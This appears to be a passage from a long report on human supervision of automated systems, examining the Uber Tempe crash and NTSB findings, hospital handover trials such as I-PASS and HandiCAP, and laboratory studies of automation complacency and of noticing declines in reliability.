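The system tracked Herzberg for 4.4 seconds before it recognised the emergency. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although its trainers taught operators to expect them. Like the frozen alarms in Ohio, the system failed without reporting a fault at any point in the trip, so only someone looking at the road could have discovered the failure.

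The times for Volvo's system come from simulations that Volvo ran for the investigators. In 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, automatic braking alone avoided the collision, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and its pedestrian detection was designed to work at speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed of about 44 mph. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a closed course with a real XC90 at the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. Volvo's automatic braking would therefore probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe.

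A warning without automatic braking would have been less reliable. Based on police measurements of its braking on that road, the car needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph. Volvo's warning would have come about 160 feet away, leaving the operator roughly 1.4 seconds to react. An operator with her foot over the brake could probably have stopped in time, but one watching a phone might not have. Uber's system recognised the emergency only when the car was about 75 feet away, so even if it had sounded its alert immediately, a very quick operator could only have reduced the force of the impact.

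### What operators had been told about the safeguards

The NTSB reports that the training covered "the system's limitations". It does not say whether instructors told operators that Volvo's warning and braking were off, or that Uber's system would wait a second before braking in an emergency. After the crash Uber kept Volvo's system on during automated driving and added it to the training. The addition suggests, but does not prove, that instructors had previously said little about Volvo's system.

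An operator who followed her instructions did not need to know either fact, because Uber had told her to watch constantly and to take over in every emergency. At Überlingen, by contrast, the controller's normal way of working assumed a conflict alert that was missing that night. Even so, knowing about the safeguards could affect how risky a glance away feels. Nobody has established what this operator believed, but someone who believes that Volvo's brakes are working in the background has a reason to think that two seconds on her phone will do no harm.

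The car would alert her in three situations:

- When it was about to leave the mapped area, it sounded a tone in advance and another when it handed over control.
- When a sensor or computer failed, it sounded a tone as it handed over.
- When it still could not prevent a collision after the second of suppression, it sounded a tone and began to slow down.

The first two alerts concern the system itself, and only the third concerns something in the road. KJZZ's *Preliminary Report* (May 2018) relayed the NTSB's early finding that the system was not designed to alert the driver to a possible collision. The final report corrects this, but an alert 0.2 seconds before impact is almost useless to a driver.

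Nineteen minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. She could therefore respond to an alert. Hearing such alerts repeatedly may have taught operators to expect one whenever they were needed, although investigators did not test this. Explicitly warning operators that the car would not alert them to hazards might have countered that expectation. Laboratory experiments on complacency test whether such information changes how often people check an automated system.

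### Individual neglect

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency. It traced all three failures to the company's poor safety culture. It also listed as factors Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

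The evidence of neglect is strong. A television show was streaming to the operator's phone from 9:16 p.m. until after the crash. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records contradict this. The investigators found no evidence that she was tired.

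An attentive driver could very probably have stopped. The NTSB calculated that the driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react, depending on whether she saw Herzberg before or after the car came out of a bend. Estimates of the distance at which Herzberg was visible vary widely. In a reconstruction under the same street lighting, an officer driving at 5 mph saw a stand-in from 637 feet, but presumably knew that somebody would be there. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported a police estimate that the driver could have seen Herzberg from 143 feet and stopped 43 feet short of her. Given the measured braking distance, she could have taken a full second to react from 143 feet and still have stopped in time, though stopping 43 feet short would have required her to react in less than half a second, which seems optimistic.

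### A duty that people cannot keep up

The NTSB also gives reasons to blame the job. It says research has consistently found that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and notes that they miss more failures when failures are rare. Uber's cars had completed this route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in automated driving across all its sites, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. An operator who looked away would nearly always have looked back to find that nothing had happened.

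The test driver also worked a long shift, from 4 p.m. to 2:30 a.m., and Uber allowed four and a half hours of driving before a compulsory break. Few people could watch a road attentively for that long without steering or braking.

However, long hours do not explain this crash, because the operator had been driving or supervising for only about 45 minutes. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and came about a quarter of an hour after she reached public roads, well within the half hour for which Bainbridge thought people could keep effective watch. She had put the phone in the centre console before leaving the garage, so she had something else to look at from the start, and her attention does not seem to have worn out during the shift.

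Habit built up over months is a better explanation. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, asked in a separate statement why anyone would behave like this, and pointed to the 73 times the driver had completed the route successfully. The board as a whole called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The term fits, because looking away for a third of the time is far too much with an experimental system that can kill someone when it fails. But we can't tell from it whether other operators with similar experience kept watching. Uber could have found out from its recordings, but it hardly looked at them.

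Both explanations seem partly correct to me, and they have different uses. The operator could have obeyed the phone rule, and it is reasonable to hold her responsible for breaking it. But Uber had to plan for 254 people in Tempe and already knew that some of its operators broke the rule. A company that makes a person its main safeguard in emergencies needs to check that she is watching, just as FirstEnergy needed to check that its alarm program was working.

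### The criminal case

The criminal case dealt only with the role of the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, according to a Reuters report by Shepardson. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) notes that the offence was an undesignated felony, meaning a court could later reclassify it.

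Because of the plea, no jury had to decide how much the design of the job excused her. The NTSB's findings don't answer that question either, since the board does not assign legal blame and the law bars its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. At Buncefield, by contrast, the prosecutions were against companies.

### A narrower job with more help

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had redesigned the operator's job as well as the car.

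| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Duties in the driver's seat | Watch, take over and report | Watch and take over |
| Limit on driving | Break after 4.5 hours, 10 hours in total | Break after 2 hours, 4 hours per shift |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of recordings | A chime when the operator looks away for several seconds, and a report to her supervisor |
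| Volvo's warning and braking | Off during automated driving | On |
| Delay before emergency braking | One second | None |

The chime would probably have made the biggest difference to this operator. More than 23 minutes before the crash, she looked away for 26.5 seconds, which would have been long enough to set off the chime and send her supervisor a report. The chime would have shown her that somebody was checking, and an attentive supervisor could have called her in. It works less well as a last-second warning, because at 44 mph the car covers about 65 feet every second and could travel 200 feet or more before the chime sounded.

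Using Volvo's automatic braking and removing the one-second delay would have protected Herzberg even if the operator never looked up. Uber also changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, knowing exactly what had gone wrong.

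The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the attention monitoring begin to address the oversight failures. Nobody can tell from Uber's experience how much each change contributes, because the company made both at the same time and also cut its cars' top speed by almost half.

The board wanted similar precautions from other developers. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, to make companies submit safety assessments and to check whether they monitor their operators adequately. It asked Arizona to require a plan for dealing with operator inattention before allowing tests. Arizona then required no application for tests with an operator on board. Pennsylvania's 2018 guidance, by contrast, called for a second operator or enhanced training in any test above 25 mph.

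### Monitors without a steering wheel

The Tempe operator had a steering wheel and pedals, but the attendant supervising a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas could intervene only with a hand-held controller. After the shuttle and a truck collided at low speed, the NTSB named the truck driver's actions and the attendant's lack of easy access to the controller as the probable causes, as ISHN's *Minor accident yields autonomous vehicle info* reported. The controller had been in a storage compartment. According to Land Line's *Safety board blames trucker, self-driving shuttle attendant for crash*, attendants must now take it out and keep it available for the whole trip.

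The attendant in Las Vegas had a clear duty but could not carry it out quickly. A robotaxi company faces the same problem if it puts a safety monitor in the passenger seat. She can see the road, but she can be responsible only for what the controls within her reach allow her to do. If she has only a button that stops the car, the company should instruct her when to press it and should not count on her to steer around a pedestrian.

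Remote assistants, who help cars from an office, are even further from the controls. Regulators allowed for remote supervision early. Arizona's 2015 order let the person who could direct a test car be inside or outside it. By 2019, according to the NTSB, California required companies that tested cars with no one on board to monitor each car's status remotely and continuously.

That requirement does not specify what a remote assistant is supposed to prevent. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver in Tempe had to brake within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend to avoid the collision. An assistant watching by video would lose part of that time to connection delay, and more if she first had to work out where the car was. She could not realistically be responsible for preventing such a collision. It makes more sense for her to help a car that has already stopped and cannot find a way to continue,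 and for the car to brake automatically in emergencies.

An assistant who looks after several cars also depends on each car to request help. The car in Tempe misjudged Herzberg for more than four seconds without detecting anything wrong with itself, so an assistant waiting for a request would have learned of the problem only after the impact.

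## Hospital handover trials: whether better briefing reduces harm

Hospitals offer the best field evidence on how much harm a better briefing prevents, which the inquiries into Buncefield and Texas City could not measure. Doctors change shifts far more often than refineries restart distillation towers. *Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events* (Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that a typical teaching hospital may have more than 4,000 handovers a day. Patients are also harmed often enough for researchers to compare one six-month period with the next. And hospitals have deliberately changed how their staff brief each other, partly because limits on junior doctors' working hours led to more handovers.

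The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, links miscommunication to about two in three of the most serious events reported to it. But that figure, like the accident reports, has no comparison group.

### The I-PASS script

The best-known study, *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2014), covers children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Residents (doctors in specialist training) on these wards adopted I-PASS, a handover script named after its five parts.

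| Part | Content | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Stable, unstable, or a "watcher" who may get worse | Watcher |
| Patient summary | Why the patient is here, what has happened and the current plan | Asthma, admitted this morning, improving on oxygen |
| Action list | Jobs for the next shift, or a statement that there are none | Check her breathing at ten and at midnight |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What could go wrong and what to do about it, or a statement that nothing is expected | If she needs more oxygen, call intensive care |
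| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions | "I check at ten and midnight, and call if her oxygen goes up" |

The hospitals expected a spoken and a written handover for every patient. Residents attended a two-hour workshop on teamwork and the script, spent an hour practising in role-plays, and had a computer module to work through alone. Senior doctors learned to observe handovers and give feedback. Each hospital also ran a publicity campaign with posters and a logo.

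### Fewer errors in the same wards

Each hospital measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and then measured again for six months at the same time of year. The hospitals started in three waves between January 2011 and May 2013. On each study ward, a research nurse went through the medical records, orders and incident reports five days a week and collected reports from nurses and residents. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after I-PASS was introduced.

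An adverse event here means harm caused by medical care, and it counts as preventable if it resulted from an error.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 5,516 | 5,224 | |
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% lower |
| Preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% lower |
| Other adverse events per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |
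| Spoken handover, minutes per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 | Not significant |

The handovers improved on all 14 elements that the researchers scored. Research assistants also followed residents for 8,128 hours and found no significant change in the time they spent with patients or at the computer. Less time with patients could have offset some of the benefit of better handovers.

### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

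No hospital kept its old handovers throughout the study, so something else could have reduced errors over the same period. The before and after periods covered the same time of year, so the drop can't be explained by residents being further into their training year. Hospitals also started at different times, so a single outside event is unlikely to explain the drop at every site. But hospitals that volunteer for a handover study may well be working on safety in other ways too.

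Starmer and colleagues accept that their design cannot definitively establish cause, but they think I-PASS is the most likely explanation. One of their better arguments is that the rate of non-preventable harm hardly changed. If the nurses had searched less thoroughly in the second period, they should have found less of both preventable and non-preventable harm.

However, the nurses knew which period they were in, and the two doctors could judge only the incidents that the nurses passed on. The doctors agreed on how to classify an incident only 70% of the time. Errors in taking patients' histories or examining them fell from 43 to zero. It is hard to believe that better handovers eliminated a whole category of error at nine hospitals, and a change in how people recorded or classified these errors seems at least as likely. Medication errors, which made up almost half the original total, did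 not fall significantly.

The results also varied between hospitals. Handovers improved at all nine, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one hospital, errors rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, although this could be due to chance. Without the hospital that had the largest fall, from 54.0 to 29.8, the overall reduction would be about 17% instead of 23%.

A real reduction still seems more likely than not. But the hospitals introduced the script, the teamwork training and the feedback together, so the study cannot show how much of any reduction was due to the script.

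### Randomised trials of structured handover

Researchers have used a stepped-wedge design because withholding training from half the hospitals for a whole study is unpopular. Every unit starts with its old handovers and switches to the new ones at a randomly assigned time. During the changeover, researchers can compare units that have switched with units that haven't, which helps separate the effect of the training from a general trend.

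Jorro-Barón and colleagues tested a Spanish version of the I-PASS handover programme in six children's intensive care units in Argentina between July 2018 and May 2019. The receiving doctor repeated the main points in 1.3% of spoken handovers before the training and 87.6% afterwards, but the rate of preventable adverse events was 60.4 per 1,000 days in hospital in both periods. Doctors also noticed little difference. In a survey, 41.5% said before the training that important information was often lost during shift changes, and 44.8% said so afterwards.

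This trial is the most direct evidence against the idea that a better handover reliably means less harm, but the identical rates make that evidence look stronger than it is. The 95% confidence interval runs from 26% fewer preventable events to 34% more. A true reduction of around 20% would fit both this result and the American one. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall from 12% to 4.5%, which is far more than anyone should expect from a handover script, and they recruited fewer patients than planned. Some units had also used the new method for only four months when the trial ended.

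A benefit may also be hard to show in intensive care. Staff there watch each patient closely, so a doctor who misses something at handover has a good chance of learning it anyway. In the illustrative calculation about alarms, this corresponds to a receiver whose catch rate is already high without the briefing.

*Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness* (Parent, LaGrone and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar trial in eight adult intensive care units. Clinicians reported that 7.2% of handovers left them poorly prepared with the new method, compared with 10.2% before. Patients did not leave intensive care sooner or spend less time on ventilators. These are crude measures of a briefing's effect, since many other things determine how long someone needs a ventilator.

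### Larger and later studies

Starmer, Spector and colleagues extended the I-PASS handover programme to 32 hospitals, most of them treating adults or children on general wards (*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, 2023). Afterwards, residents reported 47% fewer harms from problematic handovers, with major harms falling from 1.7 to 0.9 per resident per year and minor harms from 17.5 to 9.3.

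The outcome measure is the study's weak point because residents judged for themselves whether a bad handover had hurt a patient, whereas in the earlier study nurses searched the records. Residents who had just spent months learning a better method may have been less inclined to blame the handover. The study again had no control group, and the organisers chose the 32 hospitals from 80 applicants, partly for their institutional support. Six of the researchers own shares in a company that trains hospitals in handover. They point out that they designed the study before the company existed and that statisticians with no stake in it did the analysis.

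Studies in other specialties tend to repeat the Argentine pattern, in which doctors follow the script and outcomes stay much the same. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that eight of nine targeted handoff elements were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and urinary infections did not change significantly.

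Better-designed studies are still scarce. The review *Daily handover in surgery* (2024) found 16 studies that measured patient outcomes, and 11 of them provided only the lowest grade of evidence. Patients did better on seven of the twelve outcomes measured, including length of stay.

Research from 2026 has not settled whether better briefing reduces harm. *Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients* (2026) describes a structured electronic handover that included an early-warning score for sick children. Nurses made fewer handover errors and recorded fewer adverse events, and handovers took less time. But the comparison group came from an earlier period, and the researchers caution against reading the improvement as cause and effect. A Sudanese audit, *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* (2026), reports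 improvement in each part of the handover script, but relies on the original American study for evidence that such improvement reduces harm.

### Anaesthesia: handing over or staying on

Anaesthetists probably have the hospital job most like a control-room operator's. During a long operation, an anaesthetist watches heart rate, blood pressure and breathing on a screen and steps in when they drift. If her shift ends before the operation does, she hands over to a colleague while the surgeons carry on.

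In records of past operations, anaesthesia handovers are associated with more deaths and complications. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults* covers 102,156 heart operations. Within 30 days, 6.9% of patients whose anaesthetist had handed over died, compared with 2.2% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the death rate was still 1.89 times as high. A systematic review, *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes* (2026), pooled eight studies and found a 44% higher risk of death or complications in hospital after a handover. Results varied between the studies far more than chance would explain. A smaller study, *Handover of anesthesia care is associated with an increased risk of delirium*, reported unadjusted delirium rates of about 23% in elderly patients after a handover and 15%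 in the others.

Operations that outlast a shift are not typical, however. Fewer than 2% of the heart patients had a handover, and their procedures may have been longer, later or more troublesome. Adjustment reduced their death rate from about three times that of the other patients to less than twice, but it can't correct for differences missing from the records. In emergency departments, where handovers are routine, the association is much weaker. *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* (2026) followed 21,136 visits in Québec City that ended in admission. About half involved a handover, and deaths were 11% more common among those patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

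The HandiCAP trial dealt with this problem by randomising. *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (2022) reports that 12 German centres assigned 1,817 seriously ill patients either to a complete handover during major surgery or to none. Within 30 days, 30% of the handover group had died, returned to hospital or suffered a serious complication, compared with 33% of the other group. The confidence interval runs from 6.8 percentage points in favour of handover to 1.9 points against it. The 44% increase in risk found in the pooled studies would have produced a difference of about 14 points, so the trial rules out an effect close to that size, at least in this setting.

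The setting was fairly favourable to good handovers. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' summary of a talk on the trial, it excluded nights and weekends, when tired staff might hand over badly. German hospitals also have a supervising anaesthetist covering three or four operating rooms, who could provide some continuity when the person in the room changed. No centre used a standard protocol, but the investigators told the anaesthetists what information to pass on and left them to decide how. That instruction may have improved the handovers a little.

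HandiCAP does not contradict the I-PASS study, because HandiCAP compared an ordinary handover with no handover, whereas the I-PASS study compared an ordinary handover with a structured one. Every patient in both periods of the I-PASS study had doctors who changed shifts.

When one anaesthetist replaces another, information can be lost, but the replacement is rested and may notice problems the first has stopped noticing. HandiCAP measured the combined effect. If the harm and benefit roughly cancel out, a better briefing could still help by reducing the loss of information while keeping the benefit of a fresh observer. An ordinary handover could also do as much harm as I-PASS appears to prevent without HandiCAP detecting it. I-PASS was followed by 1.4 fewer preventable adverse events per 100 admissions, and HandiCAP could not exclude a harm of up to 1.9 percentage points. This comparison is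 rough because the two studies counted different outcomes.

### From patients to equipment

Some of the I-PASS script should work just as well in a control room. Its fixed order helps both people notice when something is missing. It also requires the outgoing doctor to say so when there is nothing to do or nothing to expect. In a control room, writing "No gauges stuck this shift" is more useful than leaving a box empty, because an empty box could mean either that all is well or that somebody forgot. The same ambiguity misled operators watching silent alarms.

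Contingency plans should transfer well too, because they assign a duty before anyone needs to carry it out. Nobody at Callaway had decided in advance what to do if the alarms failed. The crew could have been told, "If the alarms fail, one of you walks the panels every ten minutes."

Reading back catches a misunderstanding only if the person listening knows the right answer. At Texas City the colleague handing over had not filled the tower himself, so he might not have corrected the day operator's mistake. A doctor handing over a patient she has looked after all day is much better able to correct a mistake about that patient.

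The I-PASS trials did not test the kind of briefing that mattered most in the accidents, a warning about the state of the monitoring equipment. None of the 14 elements that the researchers scored covers this. Residents learned that a child might get worse, but not whether the alarm beside her bed was switched on. We therefore cannot tell from these trials how much such a warning would reduce harm.

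Better briefing might be worth more in a control room than on a ward. A deteriorating child usually shows signs that a nurse or a parent can notice, so staff have other chances to recover from a poor handover. A dead alarm may show no signs, though in that case the outgoing operator cannot warn anyone about it either. An operator could record when each alarm last sounded or passed a test. The closest hospital equivalent is the rule that written handovers should date vital signs and laboratory results, so that the reader can see how old they are. Anyone taking over at FirstEnergy at three o'clock and reading "last alarm 14:14" would have had a reason to ask why no alarm had sounded since.

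Assessing how ill a patient is takes judgement, and the doctor who has been treating the patient is often the best person to explain it. In a control room, a test can establish whether an alarm works and a display can show the result. Staff there may therefore need to talk less about the equipment itself and more about who will do the alarm's job while it is out of service.

Operators may also not keep up the script as well as residents do. In the I-PASS study, an average spoken handover covered about 11 patients, each with different problems. But a control-room crew hands over the same plant every day, usually in much the same condition, and after a few hundred uneventful shifts the incoming operator may be repeating the words without thinking about them.

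## Laboratory experiments on telling monitors how reliable a system is

The hospital trials did not cover warnings about the monitoring equipment. These are easier to test in a laboratory, because the experimenter decides how often a device fails and what to tell each participant about it. The experiments are less realistic, however, since nobody can get hurt and the devices fail far more often than reactor alarms do.

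### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the gauges and dealt with most malfunctions. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant for some people and alternated every ten minutes between low and high for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of the malfunctions the routine missed than people with alternating reliability did. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, participants caught the missed malfunctions very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

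*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a version with 24 people in more detail. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and the routine caught 14 at its high setting and 9 at its low one. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted. After 40 minutes, people with alternating reliability were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. Both groups had done well when they watched the gauges without automation. The experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group improved but did not catch up.

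The experimenters had told all 24 participants that the routine would look after the gauges, so they should concentrate on steering and fuel. They added that the routine was not completely reliable and that participants had to supervise it and deal with anything it missed. Despite this warning, the constant group did not stay alert. Telling people to concentrate on the other tasks may have weakened the warning. But everyone heard the same briefing, so the experiment can't show whether people without a warning would have done even worse.

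In the constant group, it made no difference whether the routine left two or seven malfunctions to the participant every ten minutes. This is odd if people learn from failures, because those with seven had more to learn from. A likely reason is that they learned nothing from the failures they overlooked. The simulation corrected each malfunction after ten seconds, so a participant who had been looking at the steering task would never know it had occurred.

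### Telling trainees about failures and letting them see some

In a later experiment in Berlin, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. They excluded one who did not follow the instructions. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, offered a diagnosis and proposed a repair. The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it.

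Half the students then practised with an aid that worked perfectly. For the other half, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training. The students recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback on their records after each practice run. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

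| | Only told that the aid could fail | Told, and saw it fail in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested per minute while the aid was quiet | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The groups were small. The 80% appears to be eight people out of ten, and the 18% two out of eleven, but the difference at the first missed fault is too large to attribute to chance. By the second, the students who had only heard the warning were doing about as well as the others, so they seem to have learned from one failure during the test what they had not learned from the warning. A plant can't rely on operators learning this way, because the first failure may cause an accident.

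Seeing the aid miss faults did not protect students from its wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training instead of missing faults. Students who had seen these later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that the aid might fail, but they did not monitor the system more while the aid was quiet. People learned to distrust the function that had failed and kept trusting the other one. A spoken briefing may well have the same limit. A supervisor who says that the aid missed two faults last week might get her staff to look for missed faults, but she would need to mention its diagnoses separately.

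### Stated trust and actual checking

Participants can say that they trust a system less without checking it more often. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, measured both trust and checking in 88 engineering students, using the same kind of spacecraft simulation. They told all the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and to always cross-check its diagnoses. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start. It then gave five or twenty correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

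Of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before, nine (20.4%) accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two (4.5%) of the 44 who had. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference.

Among students who worked through the longer version, trust ratings fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to their starting level. But these students continued to look up an average of 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% among those with no early failure. A manager who surveyed their trust at the end might have concluded that the early failure no longer affected them, although they were still checking.

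Checking the readings did not always help. Of the eleven students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, six had not looked up all the relevant readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it anyway. An audit that counts how often a reviewer opens the source document would therefore miss some important errors.

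The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That is right if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two students followed the wrong advice even after an early failure, but the number who did so fell from nine to two, which is a large improvement. The evidence for instructions alone is much thinner. Every participant in these experiments received a warning, so the comparisons measure how much experience adds to a warning and can't show how much a warning helps on its own. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, provide some evidence that such a warning reduces the bias people pick up from AI.

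### Which figure to disclose

Other experimenters have given people reliability figures, because "not completely reliable" is vague. Schuler (2024) reviews this work in a doctoral dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, and finds mixed results.

Bagheri and Jamieson used a flight simulation with the same three tasks as the complacency experiments. They told participants what share of malfunctions the routine detected and what share of normal readings it correctly left alone. Participants performed no better than people in an earlier study who had received no figures. Wang and colleagues tested an aid that identified friends and enemies in simulated combat. They told some participants its positive predictive value, the share of its positive identifications that are correct, and these participants relied on the aid more appropriately.

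The two kinds of figure measure different things, which may explain the results. In an invented example, the insurance reviewer has 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain a wrong policy figure. The checking program flags 45 of those 50, and also flags 95 of the 950 correct drafts. It is right 90% of the time on both kinds of draft, but only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are genuine. Of the 860 drafts it doesn't flag, only five are wrong. A reviewer who hears "90% accurate" will probably trust the flags too much. She needs to hear that about one flag in three is genuine and that an unflagged draft is almost always correct.

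People do not automatically believe the figures they are given. Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave participants correct or incorrect statements, some favourable and some unfavourable, about an aid that was right 75% of the time. Over two or four days, the statements did not change how often people followed the aid. In Schuler's own experiment, people who received figures adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than people who did not. Participants adjusted to the aid using feedback from each trial, so they could learn how good it was without a figure. Figures should be more useful in jobs where people seldom find out whether the system was right.

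People can also learn a system's steady level of reliability reasonably well by working with it. In *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012) tested 65 engineering students on the flight simulation. Most of them worked with an alarm that missed a fixed share of malfunctions, and after 20 minutes the students estimated its reliability.

| Actual reliability | Average estimate | Share of missed alarms the students caught |
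|---|---|---|
| 69% | 67% | 75% |
| 75% | 72% | 71% |
| 88% | 80% | 58% |
| 94% | 87% | 51% |

The students with the better alarms underestimated them, which is the safer mistake. Students with the least reliable alarm ended up looking at the gauges for as long as students with no alarm. Checking the better alarm less often was not necessarily complacent, even though the falling catch rates in the last column look like complacency. The differences in catch rates could be due to chance, and the worst alarm missed five malfunctions every ten minutes while the best missed only one. At the catch rates in the table, students with the worst alarm overlooked about 1.3 malfunctions every ten minutes, and students with the best alarm overlooked about 0.5.

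### Noticing a silent decline

Noticing that a system has become less reliable is much harder. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how far reliability must fall before people report a decline. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 participants used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches.

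Each participant worked through 12 scenarios. A scenario began with at least 60 practice trials that showed the aid's normal reliability, either 75% or 90%. Over the next 100 trials, reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points, with no signal of any change. In half the scenarios the aid's errors were false alarms, and in the other half they were missed scratches. The experimenters told participants to verify each output, compare the aid's overall reliability with the practice phase, and press a "Failure" button as soon as they judged that it had declined permanently.

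Tan and colleagues fitted a model that gives the probability *P* that a participant has reported a failure by a certain trial:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* + *b* × *L*))

*L* is the loss of reliability in percentage points. *a* reflects how readily people report a failure when reliability has not changed, and *b* reflects how much more readily they report one for each point lost. Both *a* and *b* depend on the starting reliability and on how many trials have passed.

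For an aid that starts at 90%, *a* is −3.931 and *b* is 0.407 by trial 40. With a five-point loss, *a* + *b* × *L* is −1.896, so the probability is 13%. By trial 100, *a* has risen to −2.359 and *b* to 0.514, so the sum is 0.211 and the probability is 55%. The same calculation gives the rest of this table.

| Starting reliability | Loss | Reported by trial 40 | By trial 60 | By trial 80 | By trial 100 |
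|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 2% | 4% | 6% | 9% |
| 90% | 5 points | 13% | 28% | 43% | 55% |
| 90% | 10 points | 53% | 79% | 89% | 94% |
| 75% | None | 7% | 14% | 22% | 31% |
| 75% | 5 points | 21% | 40% | 56% | 68% |
| 75% | 10 points | 49% | 73% | 85% | 91% |

Although a fall from 90% to 85% means 50% more errors, a typical participant had only slightly better than an even chance of reporting it within 100 trials. The conditions were good for noticing a decline. Unlike the operators at Salem and FirstEnergy, participants knew that a decline was possible, faced one in two out of three scenarios, and had the explicit job of watching for it.

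The percentages describe a participant with an average readiness to report, not the share of all participants who reported. The published margins of error are probably too narrow, because each of the 720 scenarios enters the analysis five times, once for each stretch of trials, while the model accounts only for differences between participants.

### Missed declines and false reports

Tan and colleagues summarise each condition by a threshold, the loss at which a typical participant has a 50% chance of having reported a failure. By trial 100, the threshold is 4.6 points for an aid that starts at 90% and 2.5 points for one that starts at 75%. Tan and colleagues suggest that people who get used to a very reliable aid dismiss its early mistakes as random, so they need more evidence before they report a decline.

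People distinguished a real decline from normal operation somewhat better when the aid had started at 90%, even though the threshold was lower for the 75% aid. With no decline, 31% of people using the 75% aid would have reported one by trial 100, compared with 9% for the 90% aid. A five-point loss raised these figures by 37 and 46 percentage points, respectively. People missed more declines with the 90% aid because they were slower to report anything.

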